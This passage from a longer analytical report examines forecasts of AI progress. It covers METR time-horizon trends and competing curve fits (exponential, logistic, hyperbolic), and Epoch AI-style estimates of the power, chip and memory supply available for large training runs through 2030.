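When the lower curve is at 5% of its maximum, the data would have to be accurate to within a few percent to show which curve is right. A logistic curve equals the exponential it started on multiplied by (1 − y/K), so at 5% of its maximum it is only 5% below that exponential. Its growth rate has also fallen by 5%, from r to r(1 − y/K), and does not halve until the inflection point.

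The example also assumes that the forecaster knows r. In practice, r has to be estimated from the same data, and a slightly lower value can account for much of the early bend. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its time horizons. Its running tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, notes that small differences in the early data can produce wildly different maxima.

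### Time horizons and the data window

Most of the debate about levelling off concerns this METR series, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced. METR gives AI models and skilled people the same tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded at it. Each model normally attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

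probability of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the length of the task, β determines how steeply success falls with length, and h is the time horizon, the length at which the probability of success is 50%. This is also a logistic curve, but it describes how one model performs on tasks of different lengths. To measure progress over time, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of h against the release date, as Epoch AI does for training compute.

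The growth rate of time horizons depends heavily on the data window. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which enlarged the task suite from 170 to 228 tasks (METR, 2026). The table gives doubling times for the old and new suites. The last two columns use the new suite, and the last one extrapolates from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, to a working month of 167 hours.

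| Start of window | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Growth per year | Horizon reaches a working month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6x | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9x | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17x | February 2027 |

Starting the window in 2024 instead of 2019 brings the date forward by 17 months. The new suite also made growth look faster in the two shorter windows, although most of the tasks were the same. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty and so reflect a slightly different trend. The row for 2019 hardly tests the effect of the new suite, because METR kept the old estimates for pre-2023 models.

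Ryan Greenblatt had noticed the window effect earlier. His *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days in 2025, 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. He had thought horizons might reach eight hours by August 2025, and concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before. Estimates for the period since 2023 have been more stable. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses a later METR file covering 26 models, gives doubling times of about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023.

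The task lengths are also disputed. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues that they are too short because METR leaves out people who failed, who would presumably have needed longer. METR thinks they are probably too long because its testers know less about each task than a professional would in their own job. If either error multiplies every length by the same factor, it changes any ceiling measured in hours but not the doubling time.

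### A maximum of about three hours

Ge and colleagues fitted their S-curve to the 15 models that had advanced the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. Their fit put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, whereas METR had reported that a logistic fit put it far in the future. Such disagreement is to be expected if the data barely constrain the curve's maximum.

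The fitting method accounts for much of the difference from METR's usual exponential. METR minimises squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so a 10% miss counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, which gives more weight to models with longer horizons. On the old suite, GPT-5.1 Codex Max has a horizon of 173 minutes and the original GPT-4 has one of 5.4 minutes, so a 10% miss on the newer model counts roughly 1,000 times as much ((173 / 5.4)²). Giving GPT-4 a horizon of zero would add only about a tenth as much squared error as a 10% miss on GPT-5.1 Codex Max. In effect, the curve's three parameters depend mostly on five models from 2025.

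METR's 95% intervals run from 2.5 to 10.3 minutes for GPT-4 and from 81 to 411 minutes for GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Both horizons are uncertain by roughly a factor of two in each direction, which favours fitting logarithms. Fitting raw values would make sense if every horizon were uncertain by about the same number of minutes.

Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. They acknowledge that this comparison isn't fair, because they chose their curve to minimise this error and METR did not. The logistic curve also has one more parameter, and they measured both errors on the data used for fitting.

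The curve's implied maximum is twice the horizon on the inflection date, 6 June 2025. On the old suite, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. Interpolating between them gives about 100 minutes on 6 June, so the implied maximum is roughly 200 minutes, or a little over three hours.

Claude Opus 4.5 came out within a week of the last model in the preprint's data and had a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. METR added it to its tracker in December 2025, seven weeks before the preprint's date. That estimate alone is weak evidence against the ceiling, because its 95% interval runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes, but later models had much longer horizons. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March, at at least 16 hours.

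These later readings come from the new suite, so they aren't directly comparable with a ceiling of 200 minutes. A generous adjustment raises the ceiling by 55%, the increase that the new suite produced for GPT-5, to about 310 minutes. The reading for Opus 4.6 is still more than twice that. The readings are also less certain than they look. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and it reported in its January update that people had completed only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so the lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

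Errors in task lengths tend to inflate the horizons of the best models. In a March note, METR (2026) calculated that correcting these errors might lower frontier horizons by about 30%, though it couldn't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%. A 60% cut would lower Opus 4.6 to 4.8 hours, slightly below the adjusted ceiling, and Mythos Preview to at least 6.4 hours, still above it. A ceiling of three to five hours could be right only with an unlikely combination of errors. That rules out this curve as a forecast, but a logistic curve with a much higher maximum would easily fit the new measurements.

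### Base models and reasoning

A single logistic curve also conflicts with this series because the curve's growth rate can only fall over time, whereas METR's doubling times get shorter as the window moves forward. The raw fit doesn't show this conflict because it gives the early models almost no weight.

Ge and colleagues also propose a model that can speed up. It divides ability into two parts, the base model and reasoning. Reasoning here means that developers explicitly train a model to work through a problem in steps before answering, as OpenAI first did with o1 in 2024. The two parts multiply:

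horizon = γ1 × base × (1 + γ2 × reasoning)

The base and reasoning terms each follow a separate logistic curve in time, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The idea is that base models improved through larger scale until it became too expensive, and reasoning training then drove further improvement. The fitted base curve has its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and the reasoning curve on 6 June 2026. Without another breakthrough of similar size, the horizon levels off.

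They also prove that a product of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point, then more and more slowly as each curve levels off, and stops growing once the last one has leveled off. A series of temporary advances can therefore look like one long exponential. But the proof covers a simpler product than the one they fitted, and growth in that simpler product never accelerates. Growth in the fitted model can accelerate because the "1 +" in its formula means that reasoning adds little while it is weak, then multiplies the horizon as it improves.

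The evidence for the two-part model is modest. Its mean squared error is 204 with logistic curves for both parts, 512 with flexible splines and 2,875 with exponentials. The logistic version's error is lower than METR's 340, but the model has more parameters, and its error is more than seven times that of the simple logistic curve. Ge and colleagues fitted it to success rates on individual tasks, so the errors again aren't strictly comparable. They list multiplying the parts and using only two of them as unproven assumptions, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible. The version they presented at a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* (2026), has a more assertive title and calls for better ways to evaluate forecasts.

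The results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview test only the simple logistic curve. The two-part model and METR's exponential give almost the same projections until about 3 July 2026, so earlier results can't distinguish between them, but they do suggest that both projections were too low. If horizons had doubled every 196 days from GPT-5's 138 minutes in August 2025, they would have reached about 7.4 hours by July 2026, or 11.5 hours if we start from GPT-5's 214 minutes on the new suite. Mythos Preview had passed both figures months earlier.

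Evidence from after July 2026 is only starting to appear. In November, METR released a new version of its plot with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds in its full title that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful.

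A separate METR study of Anthropic supports the same conclusion. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on the company's own benchmark index, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If reasoning had begun to level off in June 2026, there would probably be some sign of a slowdown by that October.

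The study has serious limitations. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also warns that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The acceleration is also clear only when the sample includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), notes that the public models alone are consistent with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress.

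Other measures show slower growth. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam measures the length of research tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI at an 80% success rate. From June to October 2026, that length grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's series would suggest. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which automatically scored benchmarks leave out. The two-part model might therefore be wrong about METR's tasks but more accurate for ordinary research, though the evidence so far covers only about four months.

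### Testing for acceleration

Growth could instead be faster than exponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this with four measures of capability, including the logarithm of METR's horizons. It fitted eight curves to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date. To compare the curves, it fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors on later AI models, then added one observation to the fitting data and repeated the process. This is much closer to real forecasting than measuring errors on the data used for the fit. The main comparison used predictions up to six months ahead.

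Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across these three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise growth rate. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems in which models get only five attempts to submit working code. A single straight line fitted this index best, though it has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

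Epoch AI and Ge and colleagues therefore largely agree that reasoning models changed the trend in 2024, but they disagree about its shape since then. Epoch AI's test doesn't settle this. Some of its eight curves could have fit a lower growth rate after a break, but none has a maximum, so the test never compared an accelerating curve with one that levels off. Epoch AI also cautions that the three accelerating measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train on them.

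Hyperbolic fits have an identification problem of their own. In August 2025, a user of the forum LessWrong called Valentin2026 published *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*. The proposed curve was

horizon = A / (tc − t)^q

where A sets the scale, tc is the date at which the horizon becomes infinite and q determines how sharply it rises. With q = 1 the fitted date was 6 November 2025, with q = 2 it was 6 May 2026, and with q = 3 it was 15 November 2026. A larger q improved the fit and postponed the date, much as a larger K postpones the inflection point of a logistic curve. All three dates have now passed, and METR still measures finite horizons.

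The hyperbola appeared to fit better because of a mistake in the comparison. Valentin2026 had fitted the hyperbola to raw horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then compared the two curves' errors on the raw values. This favours the hyperbola for the same reason it favoured the logistic curve of Ge and colleagues. Another user, gjm, fitted both curves to raw values and found a total error of 0.107 for the exponential and 0.141 for the hyperbola with q = 2. Valentin2026 checked the result, agreed and added a correction to the top of the post.

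*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Jonas Moss, 2026) shows that the data reveal little about the shape of the trend. Moss used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. Moss let ability follow four paths over time: a straight line (exponential growth in horizons), two curves that can accelerate, and an S-curve with a maximum.

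All four curves fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. On average, the straight line reached a task length of 125 years in July 2032 and the faster of the accelerating curves reached it in December 2029, while the S-curve almost never reached it. Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date, but the data hardly changed his initial assumptions about when that would happen.

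A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 would probably fit a straight line or a slightly accelerating curve best. Moss repeated the analysis with the older models, but the curves still fit almost equally well. The series had a visible kink that no single smooth curve captured well, which is consistent with Epoch AI's finding of separate trends for reasoning and non-reasoning models.

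### What a bend in the series would mean

Even a clear bend in the time-horizon series might reflect the tasks rather than a change in AI progress. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, examined this in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve and estimated it from the results of 26 AI models on all 228 tasks.

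The flexible curve is close to straight overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for AI than a 2-minute one, so models that could do one could soon do the other. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so equal steps on a log scale. On all 12 measures used, the curve also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than the straight line did, mostly because it gave better estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

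This doesn't undermine the overall exponential trend, and Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge it. Their method also estimates each model's ability without converting it into minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to METR's units, the results were almost identical to METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). The flat stretch mainly affects comparisons between models around the GPT-4 era. A forecaster whose window starts there should be careful about inferring a precise change in the speed of progress from the first few points.

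Long tasks are the greater problem for forecasts. METR's tasks in this suite go up to about 30 hours, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising in a straight line beyond that. If it rises more steeply, steady gains in ability would produce smaller and smaller increases in the horizon, and the series would bend like a logistic curve without any slowdown in the underlying progress. If difficulty flattens for a stretch, the horizon would grow faster and could resemble the start of a hyperbola. Adding longer tasks makes higher horizons measurable, but forecasters would also need to check how difficult those tasks are for AI compared with the shorter ones.

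### How long to expect a trend to last

In Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (a sigmoid is an S-curve), the blogger Scott Alexander criticises people who assume that AI progress will level off soon because exponential growth can't continue forever. He accepts that every exponential must end, but points out that we can't infer from this when it will end. United Nations demographers kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and energy forecasters kept predicting the same for solar installation, but both trends continued. Alexander's main example is the curve of Ge and colleagues. The next model released after their analysis far exceeded it.

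Alexander chose these examples because the forecasters were wrong, so they can't show how often predictions of a plateau fail. He also mentions air speed records, which did level off at about 3,500 km/h. Lohn and Musser's doubts about the 3.4-month doubling of training compute were also justified. Alexander's more useful point is that anyone predicting a plateau should explain what will cause it, ideally with a model of the process behind the trend.

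For people who don't claim to understand that process, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. He dates the current era of AI from 2019 and so expects roughly another seven years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. This figure matches a simple version of the rule:

probability of ending within s years = s / (T + s)

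where T is the age of the trend. With T = 7 and s = 2, the probability is 2/9, or 22%.

The rule still requires choosing a window. If the relevant trend is the faster growth in time horizons since 2024, T is about two years by the same count, and the probability that the trend ends within another two years is 50%. If it is the deep learning boom that began in 2012, T is 14 years and the probability is about 13%. The trend since 2024 has the shortest doubling time, but by Lindy's law, a forecaster who extrapolates it should be the least confident that it will last.

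## Estimating the supply of power and chips

Forecasters who count resources can attribute the plateau they predict to a shortage of a particular resource. In the August 2024 estimate of 2e29 FLOP for 2030, the tightest limit is power, followed by chips. For both, Epoch AI estimated the total supply in 2030, subtracted what other users will take, and calculated how much of the rest one company could devote to one training run. Its ranges are 80% intervals.

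### The power a run would need

Epoch AI started its power estimate from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100 chips. Each chip is rated at 700 watts. The rest of the server and the network nearly double this, and cooling and power distribution add about a fifth more, so the cluster needed about 1,700 watts per chip, or 27 megawatts (MW) in total.

A run of 2e29 FLOP would be about 5,000 times larger. The power it needs should grow much less, because power is a rate and depends on how efficient the chips are and how long the run lasts. Epoch AI expected three improvements by 2030:

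- Chips would perform four times as many operations per watt, if efficiency kept improving 1.28x a year.
- Developers would switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but let a chip do twice as many operations for the same power.
- Runs would last three times as long, or about 216 days instead of 72.

Together these reduce the power needed by a factor of 24. Dividing 5,000 by 24 gives roughly 200, and 200 times 27 MW is a little under 6 gigawatts (GW). For comparison, all US data centres together used about 20 GW on average in 2024, and a large aluminium smelter uses around 1 GW.

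The 6 GW figure depends on each of these improvements. The same training compute would need 17 GW if runs still lasted 72 days in 2030, or 11 GW if developers stayed with 16-bit numbers.

### The power one company could get

A single site probably couldn't supply this much. Epoch AI estimated that the largest campuses would have 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The upper end came from press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft were considering a 5 GW campus. Even at 5 GW, a training run would need more than 300 days to reach 2e29 FLOP, and a 100-day run would reach only about 7e28. Northern Virginia, the largest data-centre hub in the US, had about 5 GW across nearly 300 data centres.

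Developers can get around local limits by linking several sites, as Google reportedly did to train Gemini Ultra. Epoch AI calculated that fibre-optic connections between distant data centres could support training runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. These connections are therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle, so the relevant supply is national rather than local.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
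| Capacity of US data centres in 2024 | average use of 20 GW, at 40% to 60% of capacity | 40 GW |
| Capacity in 2030 | 40 GW growing 15% a year | 90 GW |
| Capacity for other uses in 2030 | 37 GW growing 8% a year | 60 GW |
| Capacity for AI in 2030 | 90 GW minus 60 GW | 30 GW |
| Share of the largest AI company | 33% of 30 GW | 10 GW |
| Power for one training run | 80% of 10 GW | 8 GW |

With uncertainty about the inputs, the range is 2 to 45 GW, enough for runs of 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP.

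The company's 33% share is based on chips. At the start of 2024, Google probably owned 400,000 to 1.4 million H100-equivalents out of a world total of 1.5 to 3.5 million, and Epoch AI assumed that power would be divided in roughly the same way. The 80% for training assumes that a company uses as much compute to run last year's models as it used to train them. If training compute grows 4x a year, the company now uses four units for training for every unit it uses to serve customers, so training gets 80%. The supply estimate therefore depends slightly on the trend it is supposed to test. If training compute only doubled each year, training would get 67%.

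The central estimate of 8 GW is only a third more than the 6 GW that the trend requires. The trend's power needs grow about 2.4x a year, so that margin covers four months of growth.

The estimate is also deliberately conservative. The 15% growth rate comes from forecasts by utilities and analysts of how much data centres will grow, but the industry could build faster if it paid to. An H100 cost about $30,000. Building gas power plants with carbon capture for it and buying the electricity for a nine-month run would add up to $6,000, or 20% of the chip's price. Epoch AI expected this share to reach 40% by 2030, because chips are improving faster per dollar than per watt. That would be expensive but not prohibitive. The US has also built on this scale before, adding a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010.

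The grid is hard to expand quickly. New transmission lines typically take about ten years, new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection, and transformers can take two years to arrive. Epoch AI couldn't tell how far heavy investment would overcome these delays, so it assumed no more growth than forecasters already expected. Its estimate of the power limit therefore depends partly on a judgement about how hard companies and governments will try to expand supply.

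### Why the AI share is so uncertain

The weakest step is the subtraction. AI used only about 3 of the 40 GW in 2024, so its future capacity is a small difference between two large quantities:

AI capacity in 2030 = 40 × (1 + g)^6 − 37 × (1 + n)^6

Here g is the yearly growth of all US data centres and n is the yearly growth of their other uses. Epoch AI considered 10% to 30% achievable for g and cited forecasts of about 8% to 11% for n. The table shows the formula's results for these ranges.

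| Yearly growth of all data centres | Total in 2030 | AI capacity if other uses grow 8% a year | AI capacity if other uses grow 11% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71 GW | 12 GW | 2 GW |
| 15% | 93 GW | 34 GW | 23 GW |
| 20% | 119 GW | 61 GW | 50 GW |
| 30% | 193 GW | 134 GW | 124 GW |

The total varies by a factor of 2.7 and other uses by a factor of 1.2, but the difference between them, which is the capacity left for AI, varies by a factor of about 80. Raising the total's growth from 15% to 16% a year adds 5 GW, which increases total capacity by 5% but AI capacity by 15%. Even rounding the central figures for the total and other uses from 93 and 59 GW to 90 and 60 GW lowers AI capacity from 34 to 30 GW.

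The extreme corners are unlikely. At 2 GW, AI would have less capacity in 2030 than it had in 2024. Epoch AI's full model rules this out by capping the growth rate of other uses at that of the total, which raises the lowest corner to about 5 GW. The starting level has a limited effect, because an error in it affects both the total and the other uses and so mostly cancels out. If US data centres had 33 or 50 GW in 2024 instead of 40, with 3 GW for AI in both cases, the central estimate for AI in 2030 would be 29 or 41 GW respectively.

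Better growth forecasts wouldn't entirely solve the problem, because the subtraction assumes that other uses get their power first and AI gets what is left. Cloud companies run both kinds of data centre and can move capacity to whichever earns more, as Epoch AI acknowledged. The forecasts for total growth also already include guesses about AI. For example, one source for the 15% figure assumed that AI applications would expand rapidly. Subtracting other uses from such a forecast partly recovers the guess about AI that went into it, with the errors magnified.

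Utilities also revise their forecasts when new customers appear. In 2022, Georgia Power said that new data centres and factories meant it would need 17 times as much additional electricity as it had forecast 18 months earlier.

### Packaging, memory and chips

Chip makers print many processors, called dies, on a round slice of silicon called a wafer. An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips and sits beside the processor so that data can move between them quickly. Joining the processor and memory is called advanced packaging. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does this with a process called CoWoS.

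In 2024, packaging and memory limited the output of AI chips much more than the supply of processors did. A wafer yields about 28 working H100 dies, so two million H100s would need about 71,000 wafers, only about 5% of what TSMC could produce in a year with the relevant technology.

TSMC planned to more than double its packaging capacity during 2024, from about 15,000 to 34,000 wafers a month, and then to expand it by 60% a year through 2026. Memory makers had sold nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they would make before 2026. SK Hynix, Nvidia's main supplier, expected demand to grow 60% a year, while an analyst firm expected output to grow 45%. Memory makers were increasing output two- to threefold in 2024, but much of the increase came from switching production over from ordinary memory, which they can't do indefinitely.

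From these figures, Epoch AI projected that production of AI dies would grow by 30% to 100% a year. After six years, annual production would be 4.8 times as high at the low rate and 64 times as high at the high rate. This gap accounts for much of the width of the final range. Epoch AI then added up production over the years, assumed that new chips get 44% faster each year, and allotted 10% to 40% of the total to one company's training run.

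One training run could use an estimated 100 million H100-equivalents (range 20 to 400 million). Runs lasting two to nine months would then allow 9e29 FLOP (range 1e29 to 5e30). If TSMC used all its most advanced production for AI chips from 2024 on, the range would be 1e30 to 2e31 FLOP.

A run of 2e29 FLOP needs 16 million H100s for six months, at 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. Epoch AI rounded this up to 20 million and assumed that one company could get a fifth of the world's chips, so the world would need 100 million. The supply estimate is also 100 million, but that is the number available for a single run. The chip supply is therefore about five times what the trend requires, while the power supply exceeds the requirement by a third.

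Both limits depend on the share of supply assumed to go to one company. Raising that share from 10% to 40% raises the ceiling fourfold, which is one year of growth at the recent pace. If the share is wrong, the power and chip estimates are wrong in the same direction, so their agreement isn't evidence that the share is right.

Epoch AI combined these limits with much looser ones for training data (6e28 to 2e32 FLOP) and for delays in communication between chips (3e30 to 1e32 FLOP) to get an overall limit of 2e29 FLOP. The trend reaches that limit in 2030, so the conclusion that scaling can continue through 2030 has little margin for error. If the limit were half as high, the trend would break six months earlier.

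### Why later projections differ

EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) projects that the largest training run will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Epoch AI's researchers prepared this white paper for the Electric Power Research Institute, a US research organisation. They calculated the growth of power demand from three other growth rates:

growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in run length × growth in efficiency)

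A simulation of power demand used assumed annual growth of 4.2x in training compute, 10% to 20% in run length, and 33% to 52% in efficiency, including a possible switch to 8-bit numbers. The resulting growth in power demand was 2.6x a year, with a range of 2.2x to 2.9x.

This is higher than the earlier 6 GW partly because runs lengthen more slowly. Many already lasted around 100 days, and a developer whose run takes too long risks losing to a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods. The higher starting point matters more. At the earlier rate, power would have grown from Llama's 27 MW to about 42 MW by early 2025, but the trend fitted for EPRI had already reached 80 MW.

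The 80 MW starting point is debatable, because xAI had just used about 150 MW to train Grok 3. The researchers instead fitted a line to several large models and raised it somewhat to represent the largest ones. Starting from Grok 3 would nearly double the projection for 2030, to between 8 and 31 GW.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects the size of the largest single site instead. It starts from xAI's Colossus, a data centre in Memphis that had 200,000 chips and needed 300 MW in March 2025. If past growth continued, the leading site in June 2030 would need 9 GW and contain 2 million chips costing $200 billion. The power figure assumes that demand doubles every 13 months, or grows 1.9x a year. Rounding that rate to 2x would give 11 GW.

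| Projection | Starting point | Growth per year | Power in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, needed by a run on trend | 27 MW for Llama 3.1 in 2024 | 2.4x | 6 GW |
| Epoch AI, available for one run | 3 GW for all AI data centres in North America at the end of 2023 | 1.5x for AI capacity | 8 GW (2 to 45 GW) |
| EPRI, needed by the largest run | 80 MW in early 2025 | 2.2x to 2.9x | 4 to 16 GW |
| *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, needed by the largest site | 300 MW in March 2025 | 1.9x | 9 GW |

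Only the second row estimates supply. The others show how much power developers would want if their growth continued, so the 9 GW figure is not evidence that a developer could get that much. Both later papers acknowledge this. EPRI's paper doesn't model supply limits in detail and calls it unclear whether 10 GW runs are feasible by 2030. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* says 9 GW would be so difficult to obtain at one site that companies may have to spread their training across several.

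The projections agree better on computing power than on electricity. The 2 million chips projected for 2030 would have the computing power of 20 million H100s. At 8-bit precision and 40% of peak speed, they could perform 2.5e29 FLOP in six months, close to the 2e29 FLOP in the 2024 analysis. This agreement is only weak confirmation, because both figures extrapolate the same industry's recent growth.

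EPRI's paper also avoids the subtraction by projecting total AI capacity directly. It assumes that the world had 10 GW in 2025 and the US half of it, then applies several growth rates:

- If installed computing power kept growing at its recent pace, the US would have 60 GW for AI in 2030.
- If chip production grew 70% a year, it would have 70 GW.
- If investment by the largest cloud companies grew 40% a year, it would have 50 GW.
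- If that investment grew only 5% a year, it would have 30 GW.

The range of 30 to 70 GW is far narrower than 2 to 134 GW. It may be too narrow, because every projection uses the same starting level and assumed US share. Still, the lowest projection matches the central estimate from 2024. If AI had 50 GW in 2030, one training run would get 13 GW instead of 8 under the original shares.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the older forecasts for all data centres. If the total were 90 GW and AI used 50, other uses would have only 40 GW, barely more than in 2024. For AI to have 50 GW and other uses 60, the total would have to grow 18% a year. That is plausible, since Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projected growth of 13% to 27% a year up to 2028 in a December 2024 estimate that EPRI cites.

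### The largest sites in 2025 and 2026

The sites built since 2024 mostly support the expectation of gigawatt campuses, although some of the original plans fell through. By August 2025, EPRI listed the 5 GW campus of OpenAI and Microsoft as tentative and possibly cancelled. Microsoft had also paused the later phases of a 1.5 GW site in Wisconsin. Other projects had taken their place:

| Site | Companies | Plan as of August 2025 |
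|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | OpenAI and Oracle | 1.2 GW in 2026 |
| Project Rainier, Indiana | Amazon and Anthropic | 450 MW in 2025, later 2.2 GW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1.5 GW by the end of 2027, later up to 5 GW |
| Second Memphis site | xAI | more than 1 GW, no date |

In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* listed Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis site, as the largest operating site, at about 946 MW. The trend in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* would have reached about 780 MW by then, so Colossus 2 was roughly a fifth above the trend, or three to four months ahead of it. Abilene must still have been below its planned 1.2 GW, because at that capacity it would have ranked first.

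The largest site would have to grow 1.6x a year from this level to reach 6 GW by June 2030, or 1.8x a year to reach 9 GW. Both rates are slightly slower than the recent trend. But each doubling requires a bigger construction project than the last, and a company may not use a whole site for one training run.

Some developers expected much faster growth. In 2025 Anthropic predicted that frontier training would need 5 GW by 2027, spread across a network of sites. No single site was close to 5 GW in September 2026, but that doesn't refute a prediction about a network.

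### AI's use of power and the grid

Chip sales allow a more direct test of how fast AI's power use is growing. Epoch AI's sales table lists the power rating of each type of chip. By the end of 2024, the chips sold since 2022 had a combined rating of 5.4 GW. Doubling this to allow for the rest of the equipment gives about 11 GW, close to a RAND estimate of 10.7 GW for the beginning of 2025. The same calculation gives 22 GW for the end of September 2025, so the power needed to run all AI chips sold had doubled in nine months.

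If half of these chips were in the US, the US chips needed about 11 GW. The 2024 estimate implied that AI capacity would grow 47% a year from 3 GW at the end of 2023, which gives only about 6 GW by September 2025. Starting from 11 GW, growth of 24% a year would be enough to reach 30 GW by mid-2030. The central estimate for AI capacity therefore looks too low, and the 8 GW estimate for one training run probably is too.

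The main caveat is that the table counts chips sold rather than chips running. If data centres had to wait for electricity, chips would sit in storage and sales would overstate AI's power use. A power shortage would not be visible in sales data alone until customers cut their orders. The assumption that half the chips are in the US is also rough. The US had about 75% of computing performance in the dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which would put the US figure closer to 16 GW.

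Companies have also found ways around slow grid connections. xAI ran part of Colossus on gas generators while it waited for more grid power, and Meta planned three new gas plants to supply Hyperion. These examples weaken the case for using utilities' forecasts as a ceiling, because a company that generates its own power doesn't have to wait for the utility to expand. It is limited instead by its access to turbines, fuel, pipelines and permits. A few large projects also can't show whether the whole industry could do the same, and EPRI's paper lists power plants and transmission lines as possible constraints on growth.

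### Chip output and memory

Chip makers have exceeded the expectations of 2024. Analysts expected Nvidia to ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s that year, but Epoch AI now estimates sales of about 2.7 million, including the closely related H200.

Whether production has stayed within the projected growth of 30% to 100% a year depends on what one counts. The table compares Nvidia's sales in the first nine months of 2024 and 2025, because the figures for the last quarter of 2025 are incomplete.

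| Nvidia's AI chip sales | January to September 2024 | January to September 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 2.6 million | 3.3 million | 25% |
| Dies | 2.6 million | 5.3 million | 103% |
| H100-equivalents | 2.1 million | 6.0 million | 186% |

The number of chips grew more slowly than the projection's lower bound, but the projection counted dies, and Nvidia's newer B200 and B300 chips each contain two. The number of dies grew slightly faster than the upper bound. Computing power per die rose about 41%, close to the assumed 44%. One year of one company's sales isn't enough to establish a growth rate for the decade, especially during a change of chip generations, but these sales don't support the lower half of the range.

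The industry sold about 16.5 million H100-equivalents between 2022 and the end of September 2025. If installed computing power keeps growing 2.3x a year, as Epoch AI expects, it will reach the 100 million H100-equivalents needed for a 2e29 FLOP run in late 2027. Even at 46% growth a year, it would reach that level by mid-2030. This supports the view that power will become a constraint before chips do, provided that one company can still get a fifth of the total.

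Memory supply could still change this estimate. Die production doubled and chips don't contain less memory per die than before, so the supply of high-bandwidth memory must have grown considerably faster than the 45% a year that analysts expected. The sales table ends in 2025, so it doesn't show whether memory makers kept up in 2026.

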